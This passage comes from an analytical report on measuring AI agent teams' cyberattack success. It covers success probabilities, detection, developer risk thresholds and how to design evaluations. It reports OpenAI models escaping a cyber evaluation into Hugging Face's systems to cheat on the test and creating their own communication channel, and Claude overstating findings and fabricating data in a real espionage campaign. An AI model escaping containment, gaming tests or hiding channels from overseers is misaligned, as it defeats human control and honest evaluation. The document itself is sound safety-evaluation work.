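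Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and defenders catch the team and end the campaign with probability d. Otherwise, with probability 1 − p − d, the attempt fails unnoticed and the team can try again. Let S be the chance that the team ever succeeds. It either succeeds now or fails unnoticed and is back where it started:

S = p + (1 − p − d) × S

Moving the S terms to one side gives S × (p + d) = p, so

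S = p / (p + d)

With p = 1% and d = 20%, S is 0.01/0.21, or about 4.8%. The campaign lasts fewer than five attempts on average, because each attempt has a 21% chance of ending it. If the team can make at most K attempts, its chance of success is p/(p + d) × (1 − (1 − p − d)^K).

| Attempts allowed | Chance of success without detection | Chance of success with d = 20% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
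| 10 | 9.6% | 4.3% |
| 100 | 63% | 4.8% |
| 500 | 99.3% | 4.8% |

With unlimited attempts, a team's chance of ever succeeding depends only on the ratio of p to d. If p is 1%, cutting the risk of detection from 20% to 2% raises that chance from 4.8% to 33%. Raising p to 10% instead would have the same effect. An evaluation that measures success but not detection can therefore miss a large increase in danger.

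Extra agents can make a team easier to catch. If defenders have a 5% chance of noticing each agent per attempt, independently of the others, they notice at least one of four agents about 18.5% of the time. A single agent with a 1% chance of success and a 5% chance of being noticed per attempt has about a 17% chance of ever succeeding. The team of four needs a 3.7% chance of success per attempt to match that, so it does better only if splitting up the work makes each attempt nearly four times as likely to succeed.

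The formula assumes the team makes one attempt at a time. If the team attacks 30 separate targets at once, with a 1% chance of success at each, it has a 26% chance of succeeding at least once. An alarm at one target may also come too late to protect the others. Agents are well suited to parallel attacks because someone can run many copies at once.

Catching one team doesn't stop the others either. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) models many attackers who must each break the defences on their own. If b is the small chance that one attacker gets through undiscovered, the defences are adequate only when b times the number of attackers is far below 1. With b = 4.8% and 50 independent attackers, that product is 2.4, and the chance that at least one gets through undiscovered is about 91%.

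Finally, an alarm may not end the campaign. If it only makes the defenders more careful, the team continues with a lower p, and its chance of success lies between the detection formula and the any-of-K formula.

### A single covert operation

Some actors get only one real chance, for example to steal a secret from a target that would overhaul its security after an alarm. The relevant figure is then p for that attempt, measured against an alert opponent, because a target worth such an operation probably expects to be attacked. If the actor must also stay hidden afterwards, an attempt that works but is noticed counts as a failure.

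Such an actor may also demand a high p before trying, which is the best argument for treating unreliable teams as less dangerous. If success brings a gain G and failure a loss L, trying is worthwhile on average only if p × G is greater than (1 − p) × L, or p exceeds L/(G + L). An actor that would lose nine times as much from exposure as it would gain from success needs p above 90%.

But the actor may be able to practise. Someone with a good copy of the target's network can run the team against it hundreds of times, keep the plan that works and use it once on the real target. Failures in the copy would not alert anyone. The evaluator then needs to estimate p after rehearsal, which may be far higher than the success rate of a team seeing the network for the first time.

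The argument also assumes that the attacker weighs the risk of exposure, and AI agents acting on their own may not do so as a cautious spy would. CSIS describes an incident, disclosed by OpenAI in July 2026, in which models escaped an internal cybersecurity evaluation and got into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. The models were pursuing a test score, so an evaluator can infer little about whether they would attempt an attack from a human attacker's fear of exposure.

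### Keeping control

A team that has to keep control of a system faces a stricter test. The Stuxnet worm, for example, reportedly ruined about a fifth of Iran's nuclear centrifuges by gradually interfering with them while hiding this from the control room. In such cases, K is the number of periods the team must stay in control, rather than the number of separate break-ins.

If a team has a 99% chance of keeping control each day, its chance of keeping control for 30 days is 0.99^30, or about 74%. At 95% a day, the chance is 21%. For a 90% chance of lasting 30 days, the team needs about 99.65% a day. Whether this threat is realistic therefore depends on small differences in reliability that would hardly change any-of-K success.

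The daily figure must also hold when defenders investigate and respond. Ideally it would be a guaranteed probability, because an average over quiet test days would overstate the team's capability.

All-of-K success can be too strict, however, because a team that loses control may regain it. Suppose a team in control has a 5% chance of losing it each day, and a team that has lost control has a 20% chance of regaining it each day. A team that starts in control has only a 21% chance of keeping it without interruption for a month, but in the long run it is in control 80% of the time. That may be enough for espionage, but a single interruption could make a plan to run a dangerous industrial process fail. Before choosing all-of-K success, the evaluator has to decide how long control could be interrupted without preventing the harm.

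### Several definitions for one model

A developer can use more than one definition, as OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) does for single-agent cyber tests. It reports pass@12 on hacking puzzles to measure peak skill, and the average success rate over three runs on real web vulnerabilities to measure consistency. The model passes a simulated network scenario if it succeeds at least once in 16 trials.

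OpenAI bases its definition on past incidents that caused severe harm. It found that each required advanced exploits, an attack automated from start to finish, and enough consistency to scale up the damage or avoid discovery. It therefore requires a model to do well on tests of all three before rating its cyber capability High. GPT-5.2-Codex fell short on consistency and did not get the rating. GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three thresholds, and OpenAI treated it as High as a precaution.

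Requiring consistency makes sense when an attacker needs scale or stealth. It would be the wrong test for an attacker who has many targets and needs one success, because a model could break in often enough for that purpose and still miss the threshold. OpenAI acknowledges that the simulated networks don't yet represent hardened targets whose monitoring could disrupt the model, so one success in 16 trials is weak evidence of how a model would do in a campaign that an alarm would end. GPT-5.3-Codex recorded no success in one scenario that temporarily locked the agent out for setting off too many alerts.

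Outside testers also use any-of-K success. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* lists the challenges that a later OpenAI model solved at least once, including 7 of 11 long scenarios in a suite where GPT-5.3-Codex had solved none. If an evaluator can't tell which threat is more likely, reporting both any-of-K and all-of-K success at least shows the range. According to *Claw-Eval* (2026), a wide gap between the two indicates that the model succeeds sometimes but not consistently.

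### The 2025 espionage campaign

A real campaign by AI agents shows how far the verdicts can differ. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used instances of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, together to target roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Human operators picked the targets and approved the main steps, while the agents carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work.

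Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. Logan Graham, who leads its Frontier Red Team, told Congress that most of the attempts had failed, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026). One press summary, *Chinese cyberespionage campaign targeted roughly 30 companies, foreign governments, Anthropic says* (2025), put the number of breaches at up to four. If it was four, the definitions give these results:

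| Definition | Result for the campaign |
| --- | --- |
| Guaranteed success | Not shown, since most targets held out |
| All-of-K success | No |
| Expected success rate | About 13% of targets |
| Any-of-K success | Yes |
| Sustained control | Unknown, since Anthropic didn't say how long access lasted |

The 13% is a rate per target, not per attempt, because the agents may have tried several approaches at each organisation. The agents also had human supervisors, and Anthropic could see only the group's use of Claude.

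*Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* argues that a few successes among dozens of attacks undercut Anthropic's claims. The low success rate is good evidence that the agents were unreliable. Anthropic also reported that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made up data, so the operators had to check its results. But the failures at some 26 organisations did not reduce the harm to the ones that the group breached.

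For espionage against this many organisations, any-of-K success with K of about 30 fits better, since a single breach of a government agency could do serious harm. Detection didn't limit the campaign as the p/(p + d) formula would suggest. The agents worked on several targets at once, and the group had already breached some of them when Anthropic noticed the activity, within two weeks of the first confirmed attack activity. Anthropic also found evidence that the group had passed its continuing access on to other teams, so banning the accounts may not have ended the harm.

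## Turning a tolerated risk into a threshold

The agents in the 2025 espionage campaign breached about 13% of roughly 30 targets. Keeping the chance of one or more breaches below 5% would have required a success rate per target under 0.17%, nearly 80 times lower.

That figure comes from working the any-of-K formula backwards. The tolerated campaign risk, ε, is the highest acceptable probability that a campaign succeeds at least once. If a campaign consists of K independent attempts, the team stays within the limit when

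1 − (1 − p)^K ≤ ε

The probability that every attempt fails, (1 − p)^K, must therefore be at least 1 − ε. Taking the Kth root of both sides gives 1 − p ≥ (1 − ε)^(1/K), so the highest acceptable p is

p* = 1 − (1 − ε)^(1/K)

With ε = 5%, the thresholds are:

| Attempts (K) | Threshold p* | How many times higher a 50% threshold is | How many times higher a 95% threshold is |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
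| 1 | 5% | 10 | 19 |
| 10 | 0.51% | 98 | 186 |
| 100 | 0.051% | 975 | about 1,850 |
| 1,000 | 0.0051% | about 9,700 | about 18,500 |

For small ε, p* is close to ε/K, so ten times as many attempts make the threshold about ten times lower.

The last two columns compare p* with thresholds for calling a team dangerous that may seem more natural, such as success in 50% or 95% of attempts. A team just under the 50% threshold has a 99.9% chance of at least one success in ten attempts. The 95% threshold makes sense mainly for an actor who has one chance and won't take it without near certainty. If the harm requires success in all K attempts, a team needs p of at least 0.95^(1/K) to have a 95% chance of causing it. This equals 1 − p*, or 99.49% for ten attempts.

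### Where ε and K come from

Developers rarely publish a value for ε. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that their safety frameworks, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power, typically don't use explicit quantitative risk thresholds.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. Laws in California and New York set lower minimums of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. None of these definitions includes an acceptable probability of such harm.

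A limit on expected harm can supply the tolerance, ε. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes such limits for misuse and calculates expected harm much as Murray and colleagues do. Suppose, with invented figures, that a regulator will accept $50 million of extra expected harm a year from attacks that would each cause $1 billion of harm. That allows an average of 0.05 successes a year. If attackers make 2,000 attempts a year, the chance that each succeeds, p, can be at most 0.0025%. The formula for p* gives almost the same answer, 0.0026%, for ε = 5% and K = 2,000. The tolerance also needs a time period, because a 5% risk every year adds up to about 40% over ten years.

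K depends partly on how many people the developer allows to use the model. Anterola and colleagues multiply expected harm by an exposure factor, which is 1 for a public service, lower for restricted access and possibly higher if anyone can download the model. If a restricted release would allow 10 harmful attempts and a public release 1,000, a team with p = 0.1% would be acceptable under the restricted release but at about 20 times the limit under the public one.

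An evaluator can avoid assuming that attempts are independent by requiring p to stay below ε/K, a slightly stricter limit than p*. This works because the chance of at least one success can never exceed the sum of the chances for each attempt, however the attempts are related. But the limit must hold for every attempt, and a team that learns from its failures may start below it and end above it.

Detection can make the threshold much less strict. If an alarm ends the campaign, the formula S = p/(p + d) gives a threshold of εd/(1 − ε), even with unlimited attempts. With ε = 5% and a 20% chance of detection per attempt, the threshold is about 1.05%, roughly 200 times p* for 1,000 attempts. But if the agents get better at hiding and detection falls to 2%, the threshold drops to about 0.1%. A developer who relies on detection therefore has to retest the team's stealth as well as its success rate.

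### The order in which the definitions trigger

For any p between 0 and 1 and any K above 1, any-of-K success is more likely than success in a single attempt, which is more likely than all-of-K success. As models improve, a team therefore crosses an any-of-K threshold first. Suppose, for illustration, that the odds of success (successes per failure) rise tenfold with each generation of models, and that a campaign has 100 attempts:

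| Generation | p | Chance of at least one success | Newly crossed threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.01% | 1% | None |
| 2 | 0.1% | 9.5% | Any-of-100, at p* = 0.051% |
| 3 | 1% | 63% | None |
| 4 | 9% | 99.99% | None |
| 5 | 50% | practically 100% | Expected rate of 50% |
| 6 | 91% | practically 100% | None |
| 7 | 99% | practically 100% | Reliability of 95% |

Teams would reach guaranteed success last, if at all. The seventh generation still fails about once in 100 attempts, and guaranteed success means never failing against any opponent. This order holds only if the tests use the same tasks, team and defender. A team might well reach a 50% success rate against an undefended network before it reached 0.051% against a well-defended one.

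Three generations separate the any-of-100 threshold from the 50% threshold. That gap gives developers warning time when the harm requires reliable success, as keeping control of a system does. They can treat occasional success as an early sign and prepare safeguards before the team becomes reliable. The gap gives no warning time against an attacker who needs only one success in 100 attempts, because by the fourth generation the attack is almost certain to work.

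Google builds such a gap into its framework by setting "alert thresholds" below its critical levels, so that a model should trigger an alert before it can reach a critical level between two assessments. If progress speeds up, Google may test more often or move the alert thresholds. In 2026 it also added lower levels for harm that is significant but not severe. These cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and AI systems that might undermine human control, but not cyberattacks.

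A sudden jump in capability can close the whole gap. If the odds of success rose 10,000-fold in one generation, the team in the table would go from crossing no threshold to succeeding 50% of the time. OpenAI's models, working alone, jumped from solving none of Irregular's long cyber scenarios to solving most of them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the possibility of sudden capability changes with scale as a limitation of its analysis of misaligned models.

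On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its model Astra had reached Critical, the highest level in its framework. It had come to this conclusion only the night before, based on expert assessments and results from the past few days. The framework requires OpenAI to halt further development at that level until it has specified adequate safeguards. Eleven days after that announcement, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI still described the evidence as preliminary, but cited it as a reason to strengthen monitoring and containment throughout training.

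A team can also improve suddenly without a new model. In the two-door game, letting the scout send one message raised the guaranteed probability from 1/2 to 1. Developers who test only when they train a new model would miss such a jump.

### How developers word their thresholds

The capability thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and in OpenAI's and Google's frameworks don't specify a success rate, a number of attempts or a team of agents. The companies do use numbers elsewhere. For example, one of Anthropic's criteria for automated AI research is a doubling of the rate of AI progress.

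Anthropic has moved away from fixed rules. Its first policy, from September 2023, defined capability levels and the safeguards each one required. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing if it couldn't put those safeguards in place in time. Under a 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a model could keep its existing safeguards if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the next threshold. The July 2026 version calls for strong arguments that risk is low. Anthropic explains that it can't yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. None of its four thresholds covers cyberattacks. Anterola and colleagues trace this to February 2026, when Anthropic dropped a cyber category whose threshold it had never settled.

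OpenAI rates a model's cyber capability High if the model removes bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, for example by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets". For its automated tests, the company sets "indicative thresholds" in advance, which are scores that suggest a model may have reached a given capability level. It also relies on overall judgement. Its framework doesn't include the scores, and *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary, notes that the details of the evaluations are missing too. Counting rules such as one success in 16 trials appear only in the system cards for particular models. The framework applies to "any agentic system" that substantially advances the frontier, which should include a team of agents, although it doesn't mention teams.

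Google comes closest to mentioning teams in its section on AI research, where it expects faster progress to come from "systems of models integrated with workflows" rather than from a model alone.

Meta's thresholds show that wording can affect how often an attack must succeed to meet a threshold. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) reproduces three of them. One is the automated compromise of "a best-practice-protected corporate-scale environment", which a single success could arguably satisfy. Another requires "reliable exploitation" of critical flaws that defenders don't yet know about, which suggests a high success rate, but Meta doesn't give one. The third concerns widespread economic damage from fraud and scams.

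The companies' thresholds also measure different things. Anterola and colleagues point out that the same model could reach OpenAI's High level, which depends on what the model can do, without reaching Google's cyber threshold, which depends on the expected harm. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) adds that developers often don't make clear whether they are assessing a model used by a novice or by an expert. For most of these thresholds, an outsider who knew a team's exact success rate still couldn't tell whether the team had crossed them.

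A test score fixed years ahead can become outdated, because models outgrow benchmarks and attackers and defenders change their methods. Anthropic values the flexibility of not fixing one, but concedes that developers may disagree widely about what counts as good risk assessment. The Frontier Model Forum lists as an open question how much evidence is needed to show that a model has crossed a threshold. A developer could still publish the campaign risk it tolerates (ε) and the number of attempts it assumes (K), and change its tests as needed, because neither value depends on a particular benchmark.

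### Three zeros that mean different things

Differences in counting rules make published results hard to compare. In October 2026, Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, published an audit of developers' safety documents. For each of eight developers, he looked for the earliest document since January 2025 that reported a zero or near-zero result with a count. Three had one, and all three results came from tests of single models:

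| Developer | Result | What the developer counted | Failed attempts behind the zero |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, January 2025 | 0 of 10 | Repeated runs of one task | 10 |
| Anthropic, February 2025 | 0 of 4 | Tasks solved within 30 attempts | 120, at 30 per task |
| Google, June 2025 | 0 of 13 | Challenges solved at least once in 5 to 30 attempts | 65 to 390 |

The last column comes from multiplying the number of tasks by the attempts at each. A zero under Anthropic's or Google's rule involves far more failures than OpenAI's ten, but they are spread over several tasks of different difficulty, so they can't be treated as 120 or more runs of one task.

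Once a model starts to succeed, the counting rule matters even more. A model with a 5% chance of success on every attempt at every task would, on average, score 5% if the evaluator counted runs, as OpenAI did, and about 79% if the evaluator counted tasks solved within 30 attempts, as Anthropic did. Google's rule would give anything from 23% to 79%, depending on how many attempts each challenge allowed. A reader comparing the three scores might conclude that one model was 15 times as capable as another, although all three had the same chance of success on each attempt.

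Singh warns that the audit doesn't show how common such results are, because his selection rule favoured early documents with zeros. The claims he selected for four other developers (Amazon, xAI, Meta and Microsoft) didn't specify how many tests they were based on. He found no qualifying document from Mistral.

More recent single-agent results still use different scoring rules. *CWE-bench* (2026), a set of 250 defensive security tasks, reports two scores from the same four attempts per task. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 67.1% of attempts on average and solved 79.2% of tasks at least once. *CWE-bench* also counts an attempt as a failure if a safety filter refuses the task, so a low score can reflect refusals as well as lack of skill.

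Anthropic counted individual trials when it tested the same model on CyScenarioBench, a set of ten multistage cyber operations. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026), the model completed 34 of 50 trials, with five at each challenge, when no safeguards blocked it. It could have solved between seven and ten challenges at least once, and between zero and six every time. Anthropic could settle both questions by publishing the number of successes for each challenge.

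### False alarms and missed dangers

OpenAI wants its evaluations to have "high precision and high recall". Precision is the share of alarms that are justified, and recall is the share of real dangers that set off an alarm. Lowering a threshold usually raises recall but lowers precision.

With an any-of-K threshold, false alarms mostly come from setting K, the assumed number of attempts, too high. An evaluator who assumes 1,000 attempts will flag a team with a 0.1% chance of success per attempt, even if defenders would block it after five attempts, limiting its total chance of success to 0.5%. A threshold of 50% success per attempt avoids that false alarm but misses a team with a 1% chance per attempt and 100 attempts, which has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Requiring guaranteed success produces almost no false alarms but misses nearly every real danger.

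Developers bear much of the harm from a false alarm. Extra safeguards take time, and Johnson (2026) reported one such delay in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company might extend that delay if its safety progress was unsatisfactory by January. If a company delays for a danger that doesn't exist, it loses those weeks to its competitors.

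Safeguards also hinder users, including those who defend networks. In the CyScenarioBench tests, Anthropic's normal safeguards blocked all 50 trials at the first prompt. With its access level for defensive work, four succeeded. Security firms that want to simulate full attacks need a higher level of access, which can take a few weeks to get, and individual researchers can't apply for it. Google has similar concerns about restrictions and recommends only moderate security for models that reach its cyber threshold. It argues that automated defence may limit the damage from a stolen model, so the benefits of stricter security probably don't justify the harm to innovation.

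A missed danger mainly harms people who had no part in the decision, such as the owners of a breached network and their customers. Even with a sensible threshold, an auditor can miss a danger by running a task too few times. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) measured how often AI agents do accidental damage during office tasks. On one task, an agent did damage in 4 of 16 runs, so an auditor who ran the task once would probably have seen no damage.

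The choice of ε depends on whose losses are counted, because the developer pays for safeguards but may not pay for all the damage they would prevent. In a hypothetical case, safeguards cost the developer $100 million and would prevent a campaign that does $10 billion of damage if it succeeds. Counting everyone's losses, the safeguards are worth buying once the campaign's chance of success exceeds 1%. If the developer would pay for only 5% of the damage, or $500 million, it gains from buying them only if that chance exceeds 20%. Over 100 attempts, an ε of 1% gives a p* of 0.01% per attempt, and an ε of 20% gives 0.22%. If a team's success rate per attempt is between these values, society would gain from the safeguards but the developer would lose money by buying them.

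Competition makes this worse. Anterola and colleagues argue that when one company adopts weaker triggers, others are pressured to do the same, so they recommend a common minimum standard that outsiders can check. This would also take the choice of ε away from the companies that save money by setting it high.

An agent team that succeeds only once in 1,000 attempts can still add many network break-ins if it tries often enough. Suppose human attackers make 100 attempts a year and succeed in 2% of them, while agents make another 10,000 attempts and succeed in 0.1%. The agents are 20 times less reliable but add ten successes to the humans' two. A common objection to thresholds as low as p* is that such a team adds little because people already break into networks without AI, but that is true only if the team makes few attempts.

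The comparison still needs a fixed baseline. Google measures added harm against a world without generative AI, and OpenAI against the tools available in 2021. *Toward Risk Thresholds* warns that comparing each new model with earlier AI models can make a growing danger look acceptable, because each increase may be small. Google's framework partly allows such comparisons, since Google considers the capabilities of other public models when it judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

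Developers can also shift the burden of proof by acting whenever they cannot rule out a dangerous capability, rather than waiting for proof of it. OpenAI did this with Astra when it could not rule out Critical capability. This rule protects outsiders when the evidence is thin, but it causes more false alarms. If p* is very low, the rule also stops distinguishing between teams. Ruling out p = 0.0051% from test runs alone would take tens of thousands of failures in a row, so an evaluator with a few hundred runs would have to flag every team, including harmless ones.

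## Designing runs that measure the team

An evaluator learns little from even a few hundred runs if they measure the wrong thing. The success rate p describes a team under particular conditions. Suppose two evaluators test the same four agents in the invented network. One lets the agents share notes for two hours with the defender off. The other blocks all messages, stops each run after 20 minutes and switches the defender on. The first might record eight successes in ten runs and the second none, and both records would be accurate. An evaluator who doesn't fix the conditions before seeing the results can therefore choose which success rate to report.

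### What to fix before the first run

Seven choices determine what a run measures:

| Choice | What to specify | Example for the invented network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Team | Number of agents, and the model and instructions for each | Four copies of one model, one of them in charge |
| Views | What each agent can see at the start and during the run | One sees the file server, one sees the alarm, two see only office computers |
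| Channels | Messages, shared files and shared memory, with any delay or loss | A shared notes file, and messages that take a minute to arrive |
| Budget | Time, computing power, money and tool use for the whole team | Two hours and $100 |
| Opponent policy | What the defender can see and do, what each response costs it, and any head start | May disconnect office computers but must keep the file server running |
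| Success rule | The required end state, the deadline, and who or what checks it | The file reaches an outside machine within two hours |
| Reset | Everything that goes back to its starting state between runs | The network, all accounts, the notes file and the defender's memory |

Communication channels are harder to hold fixed than they appear in the table, because agents can create their own. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the OpenAI agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 had discovered a way to communicate with one another during a cybersecurity benchmark. An evaluator testing a team without a channel therefore has to search the logs to check that the agents didn't create one.

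The rule for what counts as success can cause problems too. In a 2024 test of GPT-4 teams by Zhu and colleagues, one agent exploited a real flaw in a website, but not the flaw on the researchers' list. A benchmark could reasonably score that as a success or a failure. A danger assessment should count it as a success, because the attacker has still found a way to exploit the site.

### One run, one trial

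A team run is one trial, however many agents take part. If ten agents fail together, that counts as one failure, because they faced the same target and defender and may all have made the same mistake. A team of ten that goes through 20 runs therefore gives a sample size of 20, not 200.

The opposite mistake is to count repeated separate tries as teamwork. If ten agents work separately and the run counts as a success when any of them gets in, the evaluator has set up an any-of-10 test. If each agent has a 5% chance and the tries are independent, the group succeeds in 40% of runs. A report could then claim that teamwork had raised the success rate from 5% to 40%, although no agent had helped another.

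The same confusion can make a threshold too lenient. With a tolerated campaign risk of 5% and 100 attempts, the highest acceptable p is 0.051% per attempt. If each attempt involves ten separate agents, that limit applies to the group, and the limit for each agent is about 0.0051%. An evaluator who tested single agents against the 0.051% limit could accept agents that succeed up to ten times too often.

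To find out whether agents help each other, the evaluator needs a budget-matched baseline of agents that do not communicate and are given at least as much compute as the team. The baseline succeeds if any of its agents does. A third condition, used in TeamGym, gives one agent all the key facts.

For comparison with a danger threshold, the evaluator should use whichever arrangement succeeds most often, since someone worried about a break-in may not care whether teamwork caused it. The baseline is still useful because it shows which safeguards could work. If ten agents can succeed without exchanging messages, blocking those messages won't stop them, but limiting the number of copies might.

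### Giving both sides the same budget

*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) sets out rules for a fair comparison. The evaluator records six resources for both sides: tokens (the chunks of text a model processes) spent on reasoning, total tokens, money, time, the number of independent samples, and calls to outside tools or checkers. Matching all six is usually impossible, so the evaluator declares in advance which ones to match.

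The resources a baseline should have depend on the claim. Beating a baseline shows that communication helped the team only if the baseline had at least as much of every declared resource as the team. If a baseline with no more of any declared resource than the team does equally well, that is enough to show that communication didn't help.

Counting agents is a poor way to match budgets, because each agent also has to read what the others write. With A agents and T rounds of discussion, the same number of tokens would pay for

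AT + (T − 1) × A(A − 1) × r

separate answers, where r is the share of an answer's tokens that the model writes rather than reads. The first term covers the agents' own turns, and the second covers reading the messages of the previous round. For five agents, three rounds and r = 0.2, this gives 15 + 8 = 23. A debate of that size in Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's own experiment used as many tokens as about 22 separate answers. A baseline of five answers would have had less than a quarter of the team's budget.

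Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also re-examined nine published studies of multi-agent systems, mostly on reasoning and coding. In 123 comparisons, the multi-agent system had beaten a single answer from one model. In 53 of these, the advantage vanished when the single model could produce several answers and combine them. However, only about 15 of those 53 advantages had been larger than chance variation to begin with, so many of them may not have been real gains.

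In one of the nine, by Choi and colleagues, a debate among five agents gave the right answer 71.5% of the time on average, compared with 67.0% for a single answer and 74.7% for a majority vote among five separate answers. The debate's gain over a single agent disappears when the debate is compared with a vote taken without any discussion.

The audit can't show how often teams help in general. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so they were likely to include disappointing results. Communication can also help more when each agent sees something different, because agents that all read the same question have no new evidence to give each other.

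### When each agent holds part of the evidence

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested that case with five copies of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, which had to pick the best of four candidates. All five agents saw four criteria that favoured a wrong candidate. Six other criteria favoured the right one, but each agent saw only two of them.

| Condition | Correct answers |
| --- | --- |
| One agent with all the evidence | 92.5% |
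| Random guessing | 25% |
| Five agents receiving messages about other problems | 24.8% |
| Five agents discussing the problem | 18.2% |
| Vote among five agents | 7.7% |
| Vote among 30 answers | 1.0% |

Extra votes made the result worse because most agents favored the same wrong candidate. Discussion clearly beat the 30-answer vote, which used about as much compute, so someone who ran only those two conditions might conclude that the agents had pooled their evidence. But agents that received irrelevant messages did even better, so the discussion may have helped mainly by making agents less sure of the wrong answer.

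All five agents mentioned everything they privately knew in only 6% of the problems. The model could use the evidence when it had all of it, so the team failed at sharing rather than reasoning. A team of stronger models might share far more, so this result is a poor guide to what current models can do, but it shows why a full-information condition is useful. Without that condition, an evaluator could have taken 18.2% as a sign that the problem was too hard for the model.

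### An attacker doesn't need a majority

Most of these baselines combine answers by voting because a reasoning test accepts only one answer, but an attacker who can check whether a file has left the network doesn't need multiple attempts to agree.

Suppose each of five agents independently has a 30% chance of finding a route that works, and every agent that misses it picks the same dead end. A majority vote would then choose the working route in 16% of runs, but at least one agent would find it in 83%. A team that talks and succeeds in half its runs would beat the vote but do worse than five agents that each tried their own route without talking. For attacks with a checkable result, a success by any one agent should therefore also count as a success for the baseline. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi similarly argues that, for a fair comparison, a checker available to the team must also be available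 to the baseline.

Counting the baseline as successful when any one of its agents succeeds can favour the baseline if failures set off alarms. Five separate break-in attempts give the defender more chances to notice than one careful plan does. If a single alarm would end the real attack, the baseline agents have to work in the same network against the same defender, and an alarm caused by any of them has to end the run for all.

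Evaluators should try many team designs, since a determined attacker would, but this introduces another bias because the best of 20 designs looks good partly through luck. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi simulated 20 designs with no real advantage and found that an analysis that did not account for the search produced a false claim of an advantage 24.6% of the time, compared with 2.0% for a stricter procedure. Evaluators can avoid most of the problem by using one set of runs to choose the design and another to measure it.

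### What the 2024 zero-day team added

The GPT-4 team that Zhu and colleagues built exploited the 14 flaws 18% of the time in a single attempt and 42% of the time within five, well below the 63% that the any-of-5 formula predicts. Differences in difficulty can explain the gap, because more attempts help only with flaws that the team has some chance of exploiting. If the team had a 42% chance per attempt on six of the flaws and no chance on the other eight, its average would be 18%. Within five attempts it would exploit each of the six about 93% of the time, which averages to 40% across all 14. These invented figures come close to both observed results.

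The team's apparent advantage also depends on the measure. The team succeeded 4.3 times as often as a single GPT-4 agent when each had one attempt, but only 2.0 times as often when each had five. Dividing the team's success rates by these ratios gives the single agent a rate of about 4% on one attempt and 21% within five. A single agent with five attempts therefore succeeded slightly more often than the team with one.

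A single team attempt could also include several tries. In one attempt, a supervising agent sent a specialist to the same website three times, and the specialist exploited the listed flaw only on its third visit. The supervisor then sent another specialist, which failed three times. Some of the team's 18% therefore came from repeated tries within each attempt.

Repetition can't explain all of the team's success, because organisation also mattered. When Zhu and colleagues called specialists at random instead of letting a planner and a manager direct them, the single-attempt success rate fell 13-fold. Taking away the agents' reference documents cut the rate by more than half, so a fair test of teamwork would give the single agent those documents too.

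### Teams and single agents in 2026

Newer comparisons on security tasks don't agree on whether teams help. David and Gervais (2026), in *Towards Optimal Agentic Architectures for Offensive Security Tasks*, compared a single agent with four multi-agent arrangements. They used three models and 20 small programs with one known flaw each, and ran every combination once with the source code and once without, for 600 runs in total. A run succeeded if it found the flaw and confirmed it with a working test. Multiplying their cost per confirmed flaw by the success rate gives the average cost of a run:

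| Arrangement | Success rate | Cost per run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single agent | 50.8% | $0.03 |
| Three separate agents, best result kept | 64.2% | $0.09 |
| Three agents that vote on what to test | 45.8% | $0.10 |
| Planner directing specialists | 36.7% | $0.04 |
| Planner with a second branch | 51.7% | $0.08 |

The agents in the best arrangement did not communicate. It was close to an any-of-3 test and cost about three times as much per run as the single agent. Its advantage was 20 percentage points without the source code (95% interval 8 to 33) and about 7 points with it (95% interval 0 to 15).

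The targets varied widely in difficulty. Across all arrangements, agents confirmed the flaw in all 30 runs on two programs and in none of the 30 on four others. If every target had been equally hard, three tries with a 50.8% chance each would have produced at least one success 88% of the time.

The coordinating teams had a handicap, however. The single agent could work down its list of suspected flaws until one proved real, while the planner's team tested only its first guess and the voting team tested at most two. The voters also exchanged only votes. The study is good evidence against those particular designs, but we can infer little from it about teams that can exchange evidence freely and change their plan.

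Qi, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Team Up*, built a team that does more of that. Its agents have five roles: collecting evidence, forming hypotheses, planning, carrying out the plan, and checking which findings to keep in a shared memory. On 25 hacking challenges, with four models, the team succeeded more often than a single agent with the same budget and tools. It gained most on challenges that needed several steps.

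A single agent with the same budget as the team can use it on one long session or several fresh starts. The long session may go wrong early and waste the rest of the budget, while fresh starts might do better, so an evaluator should try both. Findings stored in the shared memory during one round guide the next, so the entire series of rounds counts as one trial.

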